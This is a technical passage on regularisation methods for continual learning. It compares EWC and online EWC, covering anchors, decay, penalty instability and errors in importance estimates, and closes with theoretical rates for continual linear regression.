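There is no separate anchor for A because $\theta^*_B$ is already a compromise between A and B, since the penalty for A was active throughout training on B. A second penalty around $\theta^*_A$ pulls the weights towards A again, so A's data count twice. By the fourth task, A has influenced all three anchors, B two and C one. Huszár describes this as a systematic bias in favour of tasks learned early.

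### One weight over a hundred tasks

A network with a single weight $w$ shows how large the bias is. Suppose the loss on the first task is $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the loss on every later task is $\tfrac12 (w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Every task then has a curvature of 1. We also assume that $\lambda$ is 1 and the importances are exactly right.

All the rules leave the weight at 0 after the first task. Without decay, the second task moves it to 0.5, as in the earlier two-task example, whether the anchors are separate or not. After the third task, the weight stays at 0.5 with separate anchors at 0 and 0.5, because it settles at the average of those anchors and the new optimum of 1. With a single anchor at 0.5 and a summed importance of 2, it moves to $(2 \times 0.5 + 1)/3$, or 0.67.

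| After task | Separate anchors | Single anchor, plain sum | Single anchor, decay 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The single anchor with a plain sum sets the weight to the running mean of the tasks' optima, the same value that training on all the tasks together would give. Separate anchors keep the weight at 0.5 however many tasks are added, even though 99 of the first 100 tasks have their optimum at 1.

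A little algebra shows why. Let $c_t$ be the optimum of task $t$ and $w_t$ the weight after it. With separate anchors,

$$w_T = \frac{1}{T}\Big(c_T + \sum_{t<T} w_t\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{T+1} = w_T + \frac{c_{T+1}-c_T}{T+1}.$$

The weight moves only if the new task's optimum differs from the previous task's. It can be written as an average of all the optima, in which task $t$ has a share of $1/(t(t+1))$ once later tasks have followed. The first task has a permanent share of 1/2, the second has 1/6, and the fiftieth has 1/2,550.

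After 100 tasks, separate anchors leave a loss of 0.125 on every task. The single anchor leaves a loss of 0.49 on the first task and almost none on the rest, for an average of 0.005. The single anchor therefore has the lower average loss, but an experiment that measured only the first task's retention would make separate anchors look better.

Huszár pointed out that larger penalty strengths for later tasks partly offset the bias, so a researcher who tunes each task's $\lambda$ automatically may never notice it. In the one-weight case, halving the first task's penalty strength brings the weight to the correct 0.67 after the third task, but it also puts the weight at 0.67 after the second task, when the correct value is 0.5.

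Separate penalties are still useful if an old task's data may return, because the network can then drop that task's penalty and relearn the task. For this case Huszár derived corrected anchors, which subtract the earlier tasks' influence from each new anchor. In the one-weight example, the second task's corrected anchor is $(2 \times 0.5 - 0)/1 = 1$, which is that task's own optimum, instead of the compromise value of 0.5. The corrected penalties add up to the same function as the single penalty, but the storage they need grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

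The correction does not stop the penalty from growing. With a plain sum, the importance is $T-1$ when task $T$ begins, so the new task moves the weight only $1/T$ of the way to its optimum, which is half the way for the second task and a hundredth for the hundredth. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same pattern for a linear network of fixed size, where the share of new information the weights can take up falls as a power of the number of tasks. This slowing is correct if every task matters equally and all depend on the same weight.

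A real network has many weights, and a new task can use those that earlier tasks left free. The number of free weights shrinks as tasks are added, because each task's importances are zero or positive and a plain sum of them never falls. If each task gave importance to a random tenth of the weights, 35 per cent would still be free after ten tasks, 12 per cent after twenty and 0.5 per cent after fifty.

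### Letting old tasks fade

With a decay of 0.9 and an importance of 1 per task, the running total levels off at 10, since $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$. For a decay of $\gamma$, the limit is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for a decay of 0.95 and 100 for 0.99. Schwarz and colleagues also multiply the total by the decay inside the penalty, so with a decay of 0.9 the importance acting on the weight levels off at 9. From then on, each new task moves the weight a tenth of the way to that task's optimum.

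Keeping plasticity constant reduces the influence of old tasks by a tenth with each new task. A task has lost about half its influence after seven further tasks and 88 per cent after twenty. Schwarz and colleagues call this graceful forgetting and consider it necessary because a network of fixed size has to lose some old knowledge to learn something new.

Implementations differ on whether to include the decay in the penalty. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* leaves it out on the grounds that it would discount earlier tasks twice. But the decay multiplies the whole penalty by the same constant, so leaving it out has the same effect as using a slightly larger $\lambda$.

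Schwarz and colleagues expected the single anchor to have a drawback, because nothing then holds the weights near the values they had after the oldest tasks. The importances also describe the loss only near the point where EWC measured them. Strictly, the method should remeasure every old task's importances at each new anchor, but that would take far too much computation.

A very small network with untuned settings was trained on five permuted-MNIST tasks to test the effect of moving the anchor. Keeping a separate anchor for each task retained the first task better than moving a single anchor. With only 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, separate anchors also gave higher accuracy on all five tasks. With 10,000 steps, holding on to the early weights made the most recent tasks harder to retain. Huszár's argument assumes that training reaches a minimum on every task. If training stops well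 short of one, the latest anchor is a poor compromise between tasks, and a second pull towards the early tasks can help.

Schwarz and colleagues also tested EWC and online EWC on a sequence of 50 tasks, each of which was to recognise the characters of one handwritten alphabet. The two methods did not differ significantly in how well they retained the first alphabet. After one pass through the sequence, average accuracy over all the alphabets was 67 per cent with EWC and 70 per cent with online EWC, a gap smaller than the variation between orderings of the tasks. For a network of 217,000 weights, EWC had to store 11.1 million numbers and online EWC 446,000.

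On a sequence of six Atari games, both EWC and online EWC made new games harder to learn. After one earlier game, the final score on a new game was 55 per cent of a dedicated network's score with EWC and 53 per cent with online EWC. After five earlier games, the figures were 54 and 57 per cent. The whole drop was present after one earlier game, before penalties had accumulated, so the result shows that the penalty was strong but provides little evidence about its growth. Schwarz and colleagues nevertheless took it as evidence that accumulated penalties constrain the network too much.

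### When the penalty outgrows the learning rate

A growing penalty can also make training unstable. At a displacement $d$ from the anchor, a quadratic penalty with curvature $h$ has slope $hd$, so one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ exceeds 2, every step overshoots the anchor and lands farther away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 300, the factor is −2, and a displacement of 0.1 becomes −0.2, then 0.4, then −0.8.

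Momentum, which adds a fraction $\mu$ of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit on $\eta h$ from 2 to $2(1+\mu)$. In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, Aryal (2026) uses a common learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. Aryal's penalty has no factor of one half, so its curvature is $2\lambda\Omega_i$, and training becomes unstable once $\lambda\Omega_i$ exceeds 190. With the one half that EWC normally includes, the limit on $\lambda\Omega_i$ is 380.

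Suppose every task adds 10 to a weight's importance, with $\lambda = 1$ and no factor of one half in the penalty. A plain sum reaches 200 after twenty tasks, so training on the twenty-first diverges, even though the same code ran without trouble on ten tasks. With a decay of 0.9 per task, the total never exceeds 100. A few weights with very high importance are enough to cause divergence, even if the average importance is modest.

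Aryal avoids the limit by taking the penalty out of the gradient. After each ordinary step on the new task, the weight moves part of the way back to its anchor $\theta_i^*$:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{\theta_i + c_i\,\theta_i^*}{1+c_i}, \qquad c_i = 2\eta\lambda\Omega_i .$$

This is a weighted average of the current value and the anchor, so it cannot overshoot the anchor, however large the importance becomes. The weight may still hardly move away from the anchor, because at $c_i = 4$ each step removes four fifths of the distance between them. The formula for the limit holds for gradient descent with momentum but does not carry over directly to Adam, which rescales every gradient.

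### Ten kitchens and a hundred

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) compared EWC and online EWC on sequences of 10 and 100 tasks. Each task is a small kitchen on a grid, where two agents have to put onions into pots, plate the soup and carry it to a counter. A program generates the layouts at random and discards any that cannot be completed. The agents train by reinforcement learning for 100 million steps in each kitchen and do not return to it.

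The score is the number of soups delivered divided by an estimate of what one agent working perfectly could deliver, so two agents who work well together can score above 1. The table gives the average score over all kitchens at the end of training on the easiest level. The last two columns give the calculated importance that has built up when the final kitchen begins, in units of one kitchen's importance, assuming every kitchen adds the same amount.

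| Kitchens | EWC score | Online EWC score | EWC importance | Online EWC importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 19 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 99 | 10.0 |

On ten kitchens, EWC scored the same as online EWC or slightly higher. On a hundred kitchens, EWC's score was 86 per cent lower than on ten, while online EWC's was 6 per cent lower. The calculated importances fit this pattern, since they are similar in size at ten tasks but differ by a factor of ten at a hundred.

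EWC's total score, the average multiplied by the number of kitchens, is 16 after ten kitchens, 20 after twenty and 23 after a hundred, so the last eighty added only 3. Online EWC's totals are 15.5, 32 and 145. Tomilin and colleagues saw the same pattern during training at the middle difficulty level, where EWC's average over a hundred kitchens stopped rising at around the twentieth, while online EWC's kept rising to the end.

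The 20-kitchen results separate forgetting from failure to learn. Tomilin and colleagues measure forgetting in each kitchen as the fraction of the agent's end-of-training score that it later loses. This was 0.02 for EWC and 0.00 for online EWC, compared with 0.70 for a network with no penalty. EWC lost only 2 per cent and still ended at 1.00, so its agents must have learned less to begin with, averaging little more than 1.00 when they finished training on each kitchen.

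Forward transfer, a measure of learning speed, supports the same conclusion. It compares the learning curve on each kitchen with that of agents trained from scratch, and negative values mean slower learning. It was −0.58 for EWC, −0.21 for online EWC and −0.32 without any penalty, so the penalty doesn't cause all of the slowdown. These figures are less reliable than the scores, because another EWC run on 20 easy kitchens in the same paper has a similar score of 0.90 but a forward transfer of +0.20.

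EWC's forgetting rose as the sequence grew longer, and it rose faster on the harder levels. At a hundred kitchens, however, it is harder to tell how much forgetting contributed to the result. A total of 23 could come from agents that learned about twenty kitchens and retained them, or from agents that learned somewhat more and forgot some.

Several features of the benchmark limit how far the result extends. The agents always know which kitchen they are in and have a separate output head for each one. When Tomilin and colleagues removed the separate heads from three methods, including EWC and MAS, each method's performance fell to about a third of its previous level. All the layouts come from one generator and involve the same recipe, so much of what the agents learn in one kitchen is useful in the next. Decay does little harm under those conditions, but online EWC could do much worse on a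 sequence of unrelated tasks.

The penalty strength, $\lambda$, also matters. Tomilin and colleagues held $\lambda$ at $10^{11}$ and the decay at 0.9 for EWC across experiments, and they mention no retuning for longer sequences. When the importances add up, a strength that suits ten or twenty kitchens is probably too high for a hundred. Schwarz and colleagues, by contrast, tuned $\lambda$ for the full sequence of 50 alphabets, and there EWC performed nearly as well as online EWC. A badly chosen $\lambda$ may therefore explain part of the drop from 1.60 to 0.23.

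Retuning does not always help, though. In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks through Recyclable Unit Gating* (2026), recurrent networks were trained on only four tasks, with a separate EWC penalty for each earlier one. No value of $\lambda$ gave a satisfactory balance, and higher values progressively impaired performance on the later tasks.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because online EWC uses both a single anchor and a decay. Tomilin and colleagues did not test the single anchor with a plain sum, which would show how much each change contributes. The gap between the two methods depends partly on the algorithm that trains the agents. On 20 easy kitchens, switching to one that updates the agents in turn raised EWC from 1.00 to 1.47 and online EWC from 1.61 to 1.80, which narrowed the gap by almost half.

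Tomilin and colleagues also added decay to MAS, which improved its score on the easy level but lowered it on the two harder ones. On 20 easy kitchens, MAS scored 1.63 with decay and 1.28 without it. On the middle level it scored 0.76 with decay and 1.07 without, and on the hardest level 0.53 and 0.81. The scores fell on the harder levels because MAS forgot more with decay. Forgetting was 0.22 on the middle level and 0.29 on the hardest, compared with close to zero without decay. The same decay of 0.9 kept enough protection with EWC's importance measure but too little with that of MAS.

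### Importance and weight changes across people

*Affect and Effect*, the January 2026 study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, tracked the accumulation more directly by measuring importances and weight changes after each person. It trained a small convolutional network on sequences of about 18 people from one dataset and 12 from another. SI and MAS used plain sums of importances, and EWC was the online version with a decay of 0.9.

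Mean importance grew roughly linearly as each person was added, though somewhat less steadily under EWC. Weight changes fell sharply over the same sequence, and by the last few people the weights barely moved, a state the study describes as "essentially frozen". Importance was significantly correlated with the size of the next weight change for every method on both datasets, except EWC on the smaller dataset. However, any quantity that rises over a sequence will correlate with one that falls, so the correlation alone does not prove that the penalty stopped the weights from moving.

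The accuracies are consistent with a network that retained more and learned less. On the larger, four-class dataset, EWC cut the average drop in accuracy on earlier people from 52 to 24 percentage points, but final average accuracy rose only from 30 to 35 per cent. On the smaller, three-class dataset, the drop shrank from 30 to 14 points and final accuracy stayed at 52 per cent. SI and MAS also reduced forgetting on both datasets, but on the smaller one their final accuracy was slightly below that of the unpenalised network.

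If early tasks constrain the weights most, the order in which people are added should matter, and *Affect and Effect* reports that it did. For one person outside the training sequence, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 under EWC across five orderings of the same people, and from 0.17 to 0.30 without any penalty. Networks trained in sequence are evidently sensitive to order even without the penalty, and these figures do not show that the penalty increases that sensitivity.

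*Affect and Effect* concludes that accumulated importance will eventually constrain the network too much, even with decay. Its sequences are too short to settle this for online EWC. If each person adds the same importance, the total with a decay factor of 0.9 reaches only 72 per cent of its limit after 12 people and 85 per cent after 18, so it would still have been rising when the sequences ended.

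## Errors in the importance estimates

The worked examples so far assumed exact importances, but in a real network these have at least three kinds of error. They describe the old task's loss only near the weights where training on it ended, and each new task can move the network further from that point. A diagonal penalty treats weights as independent, so it penalises harmless changes, and this unnecessary penalty grows with every task. Finally, importances are estimated from a limited number of examples, and a weight whose importance is underestimated on one task may stay too weakly protected for the rest of the sequence.

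### Distance from the old solution

A quadratic penalty assumes that the curvature at the old solution holds everywhere. In the earlier yes-or-no network with one weight, if 99 per cent of task A's answers are "yes", training on A ends with the weight at about 4.6. There the probability $p$ of "yes" is 0.99 and the importance is about 0.01. If a later task moves the weight one unit towards 0, A's loss rises by 0.007, while the quadratic predicts 0.005. If the weight reaches 0, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the loss rises by 0.64, while the quadratic predicts 0.10.

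The largest term that the quadratic approximation leaves out grows with the cube of the distance from the first solution, so the relative error grows roughly in proportion to the distance. If each of 49 further tasks moves the weights equally far in an unrelated direction, the weights end up seven times as far from the first solution as after one move, or 49 times as far if all the moves point the same way. Growing penalties counteract this by shortening the later moves.

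*Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) treats this loss of accuracy with distance as the main assumption behind any method that stores a local approximation. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tested it on rotated MNIST. The quadratic approximation stayed accurate reasonably far from the old solution but became inaccurate beyond some radius. It generally did better with low learning rates, which keep the weights closer to where they started.

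Larger networks may leave that radius early. In *Layers Matter*, Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) trained three image networks on a second task and compared the quadratic estimate of forgetting with the actual forgetting. They found the estimate rough after only five epochs. In two of nine runs, training on the second task improved performance on the first, which a quadratic with its minimum at the anchor cannot predict.

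The curvature also changed a great deal over a sequence. Moser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with EWC on ten tasks and measured the curvature along the steepest direction in each part of the network. In the third stage, this curvature rose from 21 after the first task to 478 after the second and 3,201 after the tenth. The ranking of the parts by curvature did not change after the second task. Importances stored early in a sequence may therefore rank layers correctly but have the wrong scale.

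### A loss that depends only on a sum

Suppose that task A's loss is $\tfrac12 (w_1+w_2)^2$ and that training on A left both weights at 0. The full curvature matrix has a 1 in all four positions. EWC keeps only the two on the diagonal, so with $\lambda = 1$ its penalty is $\tfrac12 (w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, A's loss does not change, but the penalty is 1. If both rise by 1, A's loss rises by 2, but the penalty is still 1. Using only the diagonal therefore makes the penalty too large for the first change and too small for the second.

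The next table shows the effect on a new task B, whose loss is half the squared distance from its own optimum and equals 1 at the anchor.

| B's optimum | Penalty | Final loss on B | Rise in loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Full curvature | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | Diagonal | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Full curvature | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| (1, 1) | Diagonal | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When B's optimum is at (1, −1), the network could learn B perfectly without raising A's loss, but the diagonal penalty stops it halfway. When B's optimum is at (1, 1), A's loss rises more than twice as much under the diagonal penalty as under the full-matrix penalty.

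Suppose that 49 earlier tasks all had A's loss and that the fiftieth has its optimum at (1, −1). Summing the importances gives each weight a value of 49, so the weights move only a fiftieth of the way to the new optimum, and the loss on the new task falls from 1 to 0.96. The full matrix has zero curvature in that direction and would let the network learn the task completely. Lowering $\lambda$ would allow more movement in this harmless direction, but it would also weaken protection in the harmful one, where the diagonal already penalises movement too little. This error grows with the number of weights that act together. If a task depends only on the sum of 100 weights, moving them all by the same amount does 100 times the damage that the diagonal predicts.

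### Fifty permuted-MNIST tasks

In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) measured how much the missing interactions matter over a long sequence of tasks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 permuted-MNIST tasks, keeping the network small so that its limited capacity would affect the results.

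Ritter and colleagues' penalty includes interactions between weights in the same layer but ignores those between layers. For a single example, the curvature matrix of one layer is exactly the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, which contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. One small matrix describes the layer's inputs, and the other describes how the loss curves as the layer's outputs change. They averaged each small matrix over the data and took the Kronecker product of the averages, which approximates the average of the products. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the full matrix has 100 million entries, while the two small matrices have 20,000 in total.

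With this layer-wise curvature, average accuracy over the 50 tasks was above 90 per cent, almost as high as for a network trained on all the data together. Diagonal penalties, including EWC and SI, gave lower averages, even though Ritter and colleagues tuned the optimiser and penalty strength for each method. Using a single anchor instead of separate ones also helped, especially with diagonal curvature, but less than using layer-wise instead of diagonal curvature.

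They then varied $\lambda$, which in their version multiplies each new task's curvature before it is added to the running total. At $\lambda = 1$, the value given by the Bayesian derivation, the network learned the latest task well but gradually lost the first, more slowly with layer-wise curvature than with diagonal curvature. At $\lambda = 100$, performance on the first task stayed high, with perfect retention under layer-wise curvature, but the network could no longer learn new tasks well.

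At $\lambda = 3$, the layer-wise penalty gave the best average accuracy and similar accuracy on the first and latest tasks. Ritter and colleagues found no value of $\lambda$ that balanced the two tasks this way with the diagonal penalty. This fits the two-weight example, because one multiplier cannot correct a penalty that is too strict in some directions and too lenient in others. The best $\lambda$ was above 1, which suggests that even the layer-wise penalty constrained the weights too little at $\lambda = 1$.

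A shorter sequence shows where the diagonal penalty lost accuracy. A convolutional network with a separate head for each task trained on five image datasets in turn, starting with MNIST and ending with street-view house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. These are the final accuracies in per cent:

| Method | MNIST, first | SVHN, fourth | CIFAR-10, fifth | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 87.3 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
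| EWC, diagonal | 97.8 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 83.0 |
| EWC, layer-wise | 97.9 | 85.8 | 58.8 | 85.3 |

The two versions of EWC retained MNIST equally well. The diagonal version scored about six points lower on each of the last two datasets, so its disadvantage was mostly in learning new tasks. SI learned CIFAR-10 almost as well as layer-wise EWC but forgot more of MNIST.

Ritter and colleagues also tested whether old curvature values had become outdated. After each task, they went back to the data of all earlier tasks and remeasured the curvature at the current weights, which a real continual learner could not do. Accuracy on the 50 permuted-MNIST tasks did not change significantly, and average accuracy on the five datasets was 85.4 per cent with or without remeasuring. Outdated curvature was therefore not the main problem in these experiments. The test is less informative about distance in general,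 because the refreshed penalty is still a quadratic with its minimum at the latest weights. Better curvature estimates also would not teach a network to compare classes that it never saw together, as class-incremental learning requires.

### A penalty strength for each layer

In August 2026, Moser and colleagues proposed a correction that needs less computation. It keeps EWC's diagonal but gives each layer its own penalty strength. Their reason is that, as in the sum example, a layer's average importance can understate the curvature along its steepest direction by a factor as large as the number of weights in the layer. In six networks pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, the steepest curvature of the most sensitive layer was between 22 and 195 times that of the least sensitive. Under their theory, each layer's penalty strength should be proportional to its steepest curvature if layers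 do not interact.

The first schedule divided the regularisation strength by a constant from each layer to the next. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with a small convolutional network and three runs per setting, halving the strength at each layer gave 59.8 per cent accuracy, against 57.2 per cent with equal strengths. Forgetting increased as the later layers were constrained less, so the gain came from better learning of new tasks. The schedule gave no improvement on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network.

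Setting the strengths directly from measured curvature worked less well than the theory predicts. With curvature measured on a single batch of images from the pretrained network, accuracy was lower than with equal strengths on both ResNets. Moser and colleagues then averaged the curvature over several batches, measured it again after each task, and tried taking the square root to reduce the differences between layers. The figures are average accuracies in per cent after ten tasks:

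| Strength of each layer | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 55.5 | 45.3 |
| Proportional to curvature, measured once | 57.5 | 33.0 |
| Proportional, measured again after each task | 57.0 | 46.2 |
| Square root, measured again after each task | 58.9 | 46.0 |

Moser and colleagues conclude that outdated measurements matter, but less than the exaggerated differences between layers. The ResNet-18 results fit this conclusion, since measuring again made no difference and taking the square root helped. On ResNet-50, measuring again recovered 13 points and taking the square root added nothing, so outdated measurements seem to have been the larger problem there. Even then, accuracy was only about the same as with equal strengths, given the variation between runs. On five text datasets, strengths based on curvature also did no better than equal ones.

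Layers also do not act independently. Moser and colleagues found that interactions within layers accounted for about 71 per cent of the predicted damage from a second task on ResNet-18 and 50 per cent on ResNet-50. A penalty like that of Ritter and colleagues, which covers only interactions within layers, would leave out the rest, so their result on a small network may not fully carry over to deep ones.

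### How many examples an estimate needs

Papers that use EWC rarely say how they compute the Fisher information. Van de Ven compared five common ways of computing it in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. He used five-task sequences with a separate head for each task and ran every method 30 times.

The exact method computes a gradient for every possible label of every training example. A faster version does this for only 500 examples. A third draws one label per example from the network's predictions. A fourth uses only the correct label, which gives the empirical Fisher. A fifth also uses the correct label, but combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. The popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use this fifth version, so it is probably the most common in published results.

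Averaging gradients before squaring them lets opposite gradients cancel. For gradients of +1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0. Squaring the average of 128 independent gradients centred on zero gives an importance estimate that is, on average, 128 times too small.

On split MNIST, all five methods reached about 99 per cent, compared with 85.4 without EWC, but their best values of $\lambda$ differed by orders of magnitude. Split CIFAR-10 was harder and revealed some differences:

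| Fisher computation | Accuracy, per cent | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One sampled label | 83.8 | 817 |
| Correct label | 83.3 | 817 |
| Correct label, batches of 128 | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

The standard errors are around 0.7 points, so how the Fisher was computed mattered much less than whether EWC was used at all. Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples when time is short, and warns against copying $\lambda$ from another paper because that value may suit importance estimates on a different scale and make the penalty far too weak or too strong.

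Five hundred examples were enough there, but ten can be far too few. If a weight's gradients are normally distributed with mean zero, an average of $n$ squared gradients has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. That is 45 per cent for 10 examples, 10 per cent for 200 and about 4 per cent for 1,000. The absolute error is largest for the most important weights, and all these errors are larger if extreme gradients are more common than in a normal distribution.

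Aryal tested the effect of such noise in October 2026 on 20 permuted-MNIST tasks, with two hidden layers of 256 units and one head for all tasks. As a remedy, he pulled each importance a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the mean of its layer:

$$\tilde\Omega_i = (1-\beta)\,\Omega_i + \beta\,\bar\Omega .$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. With $\beta = 0.25$, importances of 10 and 0.1 become about 8.8 and 1.3. Every task keeps the same total importance, so shrinkage only redistributes protection among the weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent without shrinkage, and the change in points with $\beta = 0.25$, over ten runs:

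| Examples per task | EWC | Change for EWC | MAS | Change for MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.7 | +19.6 | 80.2 | +2.1 |
| 50 | 75.8 | +6.2 | 81.6 | +0.9 |
| 200 | 82.2 | +0.1 | 80.9 | +1.9 |
| 1,000 | 83.2 | −0.4 | 81.5 | +1.1 |

With ten examples, EWC mostly protected weights that happened to have large gradients in that sample. Shrinkage spread the protection more evenly and recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. With 1,000 examples, the estimates had little noise for shrinkage to correct. MAS needed fewer examples, probably because it averages the absolute values of gradients instead of their squares, so extreme gradients count for less.

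Aryal chose one $\lambda$ for each method, using 200 examples and no shrinkage. Some of EWC's loss at ten examples may therefore come from a $\lambda$ that no longer suited the importance estimates.

On ten split CIFAR-100 tasks with separate heads, the same shrinkage lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points for EWC, SI and MAS. Forgetting was under 2 points without shrinkage, so extra protection could prevent little. Accuracy on newly learned tasks fell by 1.5 to 3.5 points because shrinkage adds protection to weights that new tasks would otherwise use freely. These comparisons had only five runs each, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

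Whether noise in the importance estimates builds up over a sequence depends on how many tasks use the same weight. If 20 tasks depend on a weight equally and each contributes ten examples, a plain sum of their estimates is as accurate as one estimate from 200 examples. A weight that matters to a single task gets only one estimate. If that estimate is too low, any later task can overwrite the weight, and if it is too high, a plain sum restricts the weight for the rest of the sequence. Networks trained on permuted MNIST probably have many such weights, since Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that the network largely uses separate weights in the early layers for different shuffles.

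### Errors that more examples do not remove

Aryal interprets the lasting gain for MAS as a sign that the importance measure itself is biased. Shrinkage gives every weight some minimum protection, which could limit the slow drift of weights with low estimated importance for every task. He did not test this explanation, and tuning $\lambda$ separately for each value of $\beta$ might remove the gain.

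Liu and Chang identify a possible bias in MAS. In the final layer, MAS sets each weight's importance in proportion to the size of the output score it feeds, regardless of sign. A class with a score of −10 may already have almost no probability, so raising the score to −9 would make no practical difference. MAS still strongly protects the weights that feed this score, which reduces plasticity.

EWC has nearly the opposite problem when it uses only the labels given in the data. In the one-weight network with $p = 0.99$, an example labelled "yes" contributes $(1-p)^2$, or 0.0001, to the weight's importance, while an example wrongly labelled "no" contributes $p^2$, or 0.98. One labelling mistake counts as much as roughly 9,800 correct examples. When Wiest flipped 5 per cent of the labels for a small two-class network, the flipped examples supplied 78 per cent of the total importance.

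If the code does not rescale each task's importances, an easy task that the network learns with high confidence gets less protection than a hard one. Neither more data nor a longer sequence of tasks would correct this imbalance. *Affect and Effect* raises the related concern that noise in brain recordings can inflate the importance of weights that respond to it.

Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its loss gradient at the network's output, with a small constant added to avoid division by zero. In the test with flipped labels, this reduced the flipped examples' share from 78 to 5 per cent. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects, it raised EWC's final accuracy by 2.0 points over ten orderings of the classes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1. On a sequence of text tasks, it made no clear difference.

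Liu and Chang instead reverse the signs of the output scores when computing importance, so that confident correct predictions produce large gradients. They report clear gains over EWC on image sequences. However, when Wiest compared the methods on ImageNet-R, each at its best setting, Liu and Chang's correction reached 56.9 per cent, below ordinary EWC at 59.8 and Wiest's version at 63.3.

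## How much forgetting a penalty can prevent in theory

When EWC or SI does poorly on a long sequence, the cause may be noisy importance estimates, a badly chosen $\lambda$, or a limit that applies to any stored penalty. Experiments on deep networks rarely separate the three, so theorists study linear models, where they can calculate a penalty's effect exactly. Their results are more encouraging than the experimental ones. If one setting of the weights solves every task and the tasks come in random order, the loss on earlier tasks falls as the sequence gets longer.

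### Tasks as sets of linear equations

In continual linear regression, each task $m$ is a set of linear equations, $X_m w = y_m$. Each row of the matrix $X_m$ holds one example's inputs, $y_m$ holds the correct outputs, and $w$ holds the weights. A task usually has fewer equations than weights, so it has many solutions. The main assumption is that at least one setting of the weights, $w^*$, solves every task.

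At step $t$ the learner sees one task and minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert X_t w - y_t\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert^2 .$$

This is EWC's penalty with a single anchor and an importance of 1 for every weight. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier theoretical work in using equal importances, and points to experiments in which such a penalty did about as well as importance-weighted ones.

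Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, describe the geometry. Without a penalty, training to convergence moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the new task. The old weights, the new weights and $w^*$ then form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 = \lVert w_{t-1} - w^*\rVert^2 - \lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert^2 .$$

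Every step that moves the weights brings them closer to the shared solution. With a penalty, the weights still get closer, but they stop part of the way to the current task's nearest solution. If the task is a single equation whose input vector has length 1, they cover $1/(1+\lambda)$ of that distance.

Training can move the weights closer to $w^*$ and still cause forgetting. Let task A be $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ and task B be $w_1 = 1$, so the shared solution $w^*$ is $(1, -1)$. The weights start at $(0, 0)$, which solves A. Training on B without a penalty moves them to $(1, 0)$, which is closer to $w^*$ but raises the loss on A from 0 to 0.5. Training on A again moves the weights to $(0.5, -0.5)$, and training on B again moves them to $(1, -0.5)$, where the loss on A is 0.125. Each further round of A and then B divides that loss by four.

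The theorems concern the average loss after $k$ steps over a collection of $M$ tasks,

$$L(w_k) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert X_m w_k - y_m\rVert^2 .$$

This includes tasks the learner has not yet seen. Under random task orders, it is usually close to the average loss on the tasks seen so far.

### Rates with and without a penalty

Levinstein and colleagues compared three guarantees for the case where each task is drawn at random from the collection, with repeats allowed, and the labels contain no noise. The first guarantee comes from *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the factor by which each guarantee falls between 10 and 100 tasks.

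| Penalty strength | Loss after $k$ tasks, at most a constant times | Reduction from 10 to 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1/k^{1/4}$ | 1.8 |
| Fixed | $(\ln k)/k$ | 5 |
| Rising during the sequence | $1/k$ | 10 |

No method can guarantee a faster rate than $1/k$ here, because a task that makes up $1/k$ of the collection has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in $k$ draws, and its loss has weight $1/k$ in the average.

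Let $R$ be the largest factor by which any task's data matrix can stretch a vector of weights. The fixed strength is $\lambda = R^2(\ln k - 1)$, which is $3.6R^2$ for 100 tasks. The rising strength is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2} .$$

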